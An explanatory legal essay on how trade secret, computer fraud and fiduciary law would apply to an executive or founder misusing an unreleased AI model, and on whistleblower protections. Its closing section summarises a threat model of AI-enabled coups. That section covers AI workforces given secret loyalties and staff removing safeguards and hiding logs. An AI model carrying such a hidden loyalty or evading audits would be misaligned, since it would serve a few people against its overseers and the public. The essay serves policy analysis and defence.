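Suppose a chief executive asks the board for exclusive use of an unreleased model for "strategic work", and the board agrees. The chief executive and a few staff then use it to plan takeovers, lobby Congress and design campaigns to win over the public. The company has consented, so this is neither misappropriation nor theft. It does not breach the chief executive's contract, and the CFAA does not apply because the company granted the access.

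The approval covers only what the board agreed to. If the directors approved security testing and the chief executive used the model to trade shares privately, the directors did not consent to the trading. Getting a trade secret by deceiving its owner can be theft under section 1832, and Law360 notes that prosecutors could also charge it as mail or wire fraud. But a chief executive who already had access to the model could argue that they gained nothing new by deceiving the board. A vaguely worded approval would make such a case even harder.

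The board can consent only for its own company. If the chief executive uses the model to break into a competitor's network, the CFAA still applies because the competitor has not authorised the access. Directors who knowingly agreed to the plan could face conspiracy charges. The statutory definition of an owner includes licence holders, so a cloud provider with an exclusive licence to the model could argue that the board had no right to approve a use that the licence forbids.

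Directors and officers also have fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. These duties are unlikely to stop a chief executive who has the board's approval. Courts usually defer to directors who are well informed, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. If the misuse makes money for shareholders, they have little reason to object, even if it harms everyone else.

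### A founder who controls the company

The executive in the third test case has loyal staff use an unreleased model for private trading, research on critics and a political campaign, but no one takes anything out of the company. Suppose the executive is also the founder, holds most of the shareholder votes and has not asked the board for approval.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) may cover a founder who uses the company's model for private trading. It forbids using another's trade secret without consent if the user has a duty to limit its use. The weights belong to the company, and running them for private trading is arguably a use. The founder would argue that the directors implicitly consented by leaving the founder to decide how to run the company. A judge may never hear that argument, because only the trade secret's owner can bring a private suit under the DTSA, and the owner is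 the company, which the founder controls.

Federal prosecutors don't need the company's permission, but section 1832 fits the facts badly. Its list of forbidden acts does not include "use", so prosecutors would have to argue that the founder "appropriated" the model, or copied it without authorization by loading it onto another server. They would also have to prove that the founder intended someone other than the company to benefit economically, which is easier if the model was used for share trading than for a political campaign. And they would have to show that the founder meant to injure the company or knew that it would be injured, even though the company still has its model.

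Section 1836(a) also lets the Attorney General seek a civil injunction against any violation of the federal trade secret chapter, whether or not the company wants one. The Attorney General would still have to prove a violation, but to a lower standard than in a prosecution. This looks like the most useful trade secret provision against a founder, if the administration is willing to use it.

The CFAA is unlikely to help. Robin Youmans owned 49 percent of Allied Portables, a Florida portable toilet company, and managed it with "unfettered access" to its information. After a dispute, the company fired her as manager and sued, alleging that she had told an employee to change the login details for its accounting programs and shut the majority owner out of its systems. In 2015 a federal judge dismissed the CFAA claim because the company had not adequately alleged that she exceeded her access.

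*How To Make Computer Fraud Claims Stick*, an article by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, advised employers after that case to write policies allowing computer access only for business purposes. *Van Buren* has since made that advice out of date, but technical limits still matter. If the board cut off the founder's access to the weights, bypassing the block could be a federal crime. But a founder who controls the board could have the access restored.

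The founder's employment contract, if there is one, may forbid private use of the model, but the company, which the founder runs, would have to enforce it. In practice, the remaining claim is breach of fiduciary duty. Officers, directors and controlling shareholders may not use the company's property to enrich themselves at its expense. A minority shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, and a judge can order the founder to hand over the profits or stop the private use.

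Shareholders can bring such a suit only if they find out about the misuse, which is difficult if the only witnesses are loyal to the founder. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they must usually ask the board to sue or show why asking would be futile. Any money recovered goes to the company, which the founder still controls. Critics whom the founder investigated have no claim, because the founder owes the duty to the company and its shareholders. If the founder owns every share of a solvent company, hardly anyone can sue for breach of that duty.

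Some of the founder's projects might break other laws. Threatening to publish damaging material unless a critic pays is blackmail. Federal law forbids corporations from contributing to candidates, so giving a candidate's campaign free use of the company's model could be an illegal contribution. But a founder can legally seek power by running for office, buying a newspaper, lobbying, or paying for research into an opponent's public record. A very capable model could make each of these far more effective, and they would still be legal.

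### Government use and presidential pardons

Under Section 1833(a), trade secret law does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. If an agency copies a developer's weights under a valid warrant, the developer can't sue it for misappropriation. The exemption is reasonable, since investigators need to examine companies' secrets, but it also means that trade secret law does not protect against a government that lawfully gathers powerful models for its own use.

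The words "otherwise lawful" would exclude an agency that took the weights without any legal authority. An official who sold them for personal profit would not qualify either, because that is not an activity of the government. If the government lawfully takes a secret, the owner may still be able to claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Compensation would protect the developer's investment, but the government would keep the model.

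The President can also pardon federal crimes, including theft of trade secrets and computer fraud. Anthony Levandowski's pardon spared him prison after he had admitted guilt, but a president can also pardon someone before any charges are filed, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon. An executive who misused a model to help a president could therefore hope for a pardon before an investigation had finished.

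A presidential pardon cannot cover future crimes or stop a state prosecution. California could still charge an executive under its computer crime law, though the executive's broad permission to use the company's systems would be an obstacle under that law too. State prosecutors would also need evidence, and federal agents might have most of it.

### How secrecy can protect misconduct

An employee who sees the founder misusing the model may be the only person able to expose the misuse, but trade secret law and confidentiality agreements can discourage them. To describe the misconduct convincingly, the employee may have to reveal what an unreleased model can do, who has access and how the company tests it. Some of this could be a real trade secret, and all of it is probably confidential under a contract as broad as xAI's. The company might lose if it sued, but the cost of defending a lawsuit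 would frighten most employees.

Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2016. Section 1833(b) gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret:

- in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law; or
- in a court filing made under seal.

The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. The official can be federal, state or local, so an employee who distrusts the administration in Washington can go to a state attorney general. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may also use the secret in that case, if they file it under seal. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires employers to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that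 explains how to report violations. An employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify.

The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, posting on social media or warning the company's customers. It does not excuse unlawful access either. An employee who breaks into the founder's restricted folder to collect proof may be protected when giving the contents to a prosecutor, but can still be liable for the break-in. The immunity provision mentions only trade secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime.

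The requirement that the employee suspect a violation of law leaves a more serious gap here. An employee who sees the founder trading on the company's model could reasonably suspect fraud, but one who sees the founder use it to build political influence by lawful means has nothing illegal to report. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by protecting certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But it defines such risks mainly by mass casualties and very large property losses, so it would not cover most quiet political uses of a model.

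### Whether a company leader could seize power

The founder's private projects fall well short of a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that leaders of the most advanced AI projects could eventually stage one, and that they are among the people most likely to try, along with heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

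*AI-enabled coups* centres on the cooperation that even dictators need from soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems could do that work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer willing people. Without anyone stealing a model, the leader might make the AI workforce openly loyal, or give it a secret loyalty that survives after other organisations start using it. A few people could also keep the most dangerous abilities for themselves, again without theft.

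A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is a weaker check than it looks if investors and staff side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after investors pressed for his return and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. The check is weaker still if the chief executive also controls the votes.

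Investors have a lot to lose from a criminal or reckless leader, and large investors can withhold money that a developer needs for its next data centre. But they may not know what a few people are doing with an unreleased model. They might also tolerate a leader's growing political influence if it brought the company contracts and favourable laws.

The objection that staff could stop a leader is stronger. A leader still needs engineers to keep the model running, remove its safeguards and hide the logs, and any of them could refuse, resign or go to the authorities. The same 2023 dispute showed how much influence employees have when they act together. But a secret project doesn't need the support of 700 people. It needs a small group to stay silent, and the leader can choose that group. The group can also be smaller as AI does more of the engineering.

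To guard against this, *AI-enabled coups* proposes that developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models with several parties. A board could start by requiring its written consent for any restricted use of an unreleased model and having outside auditors check the usage logs. A founder who controls the board could cancel both measures, but they would be much harder to remove if a law or a contract with an outside party required them.
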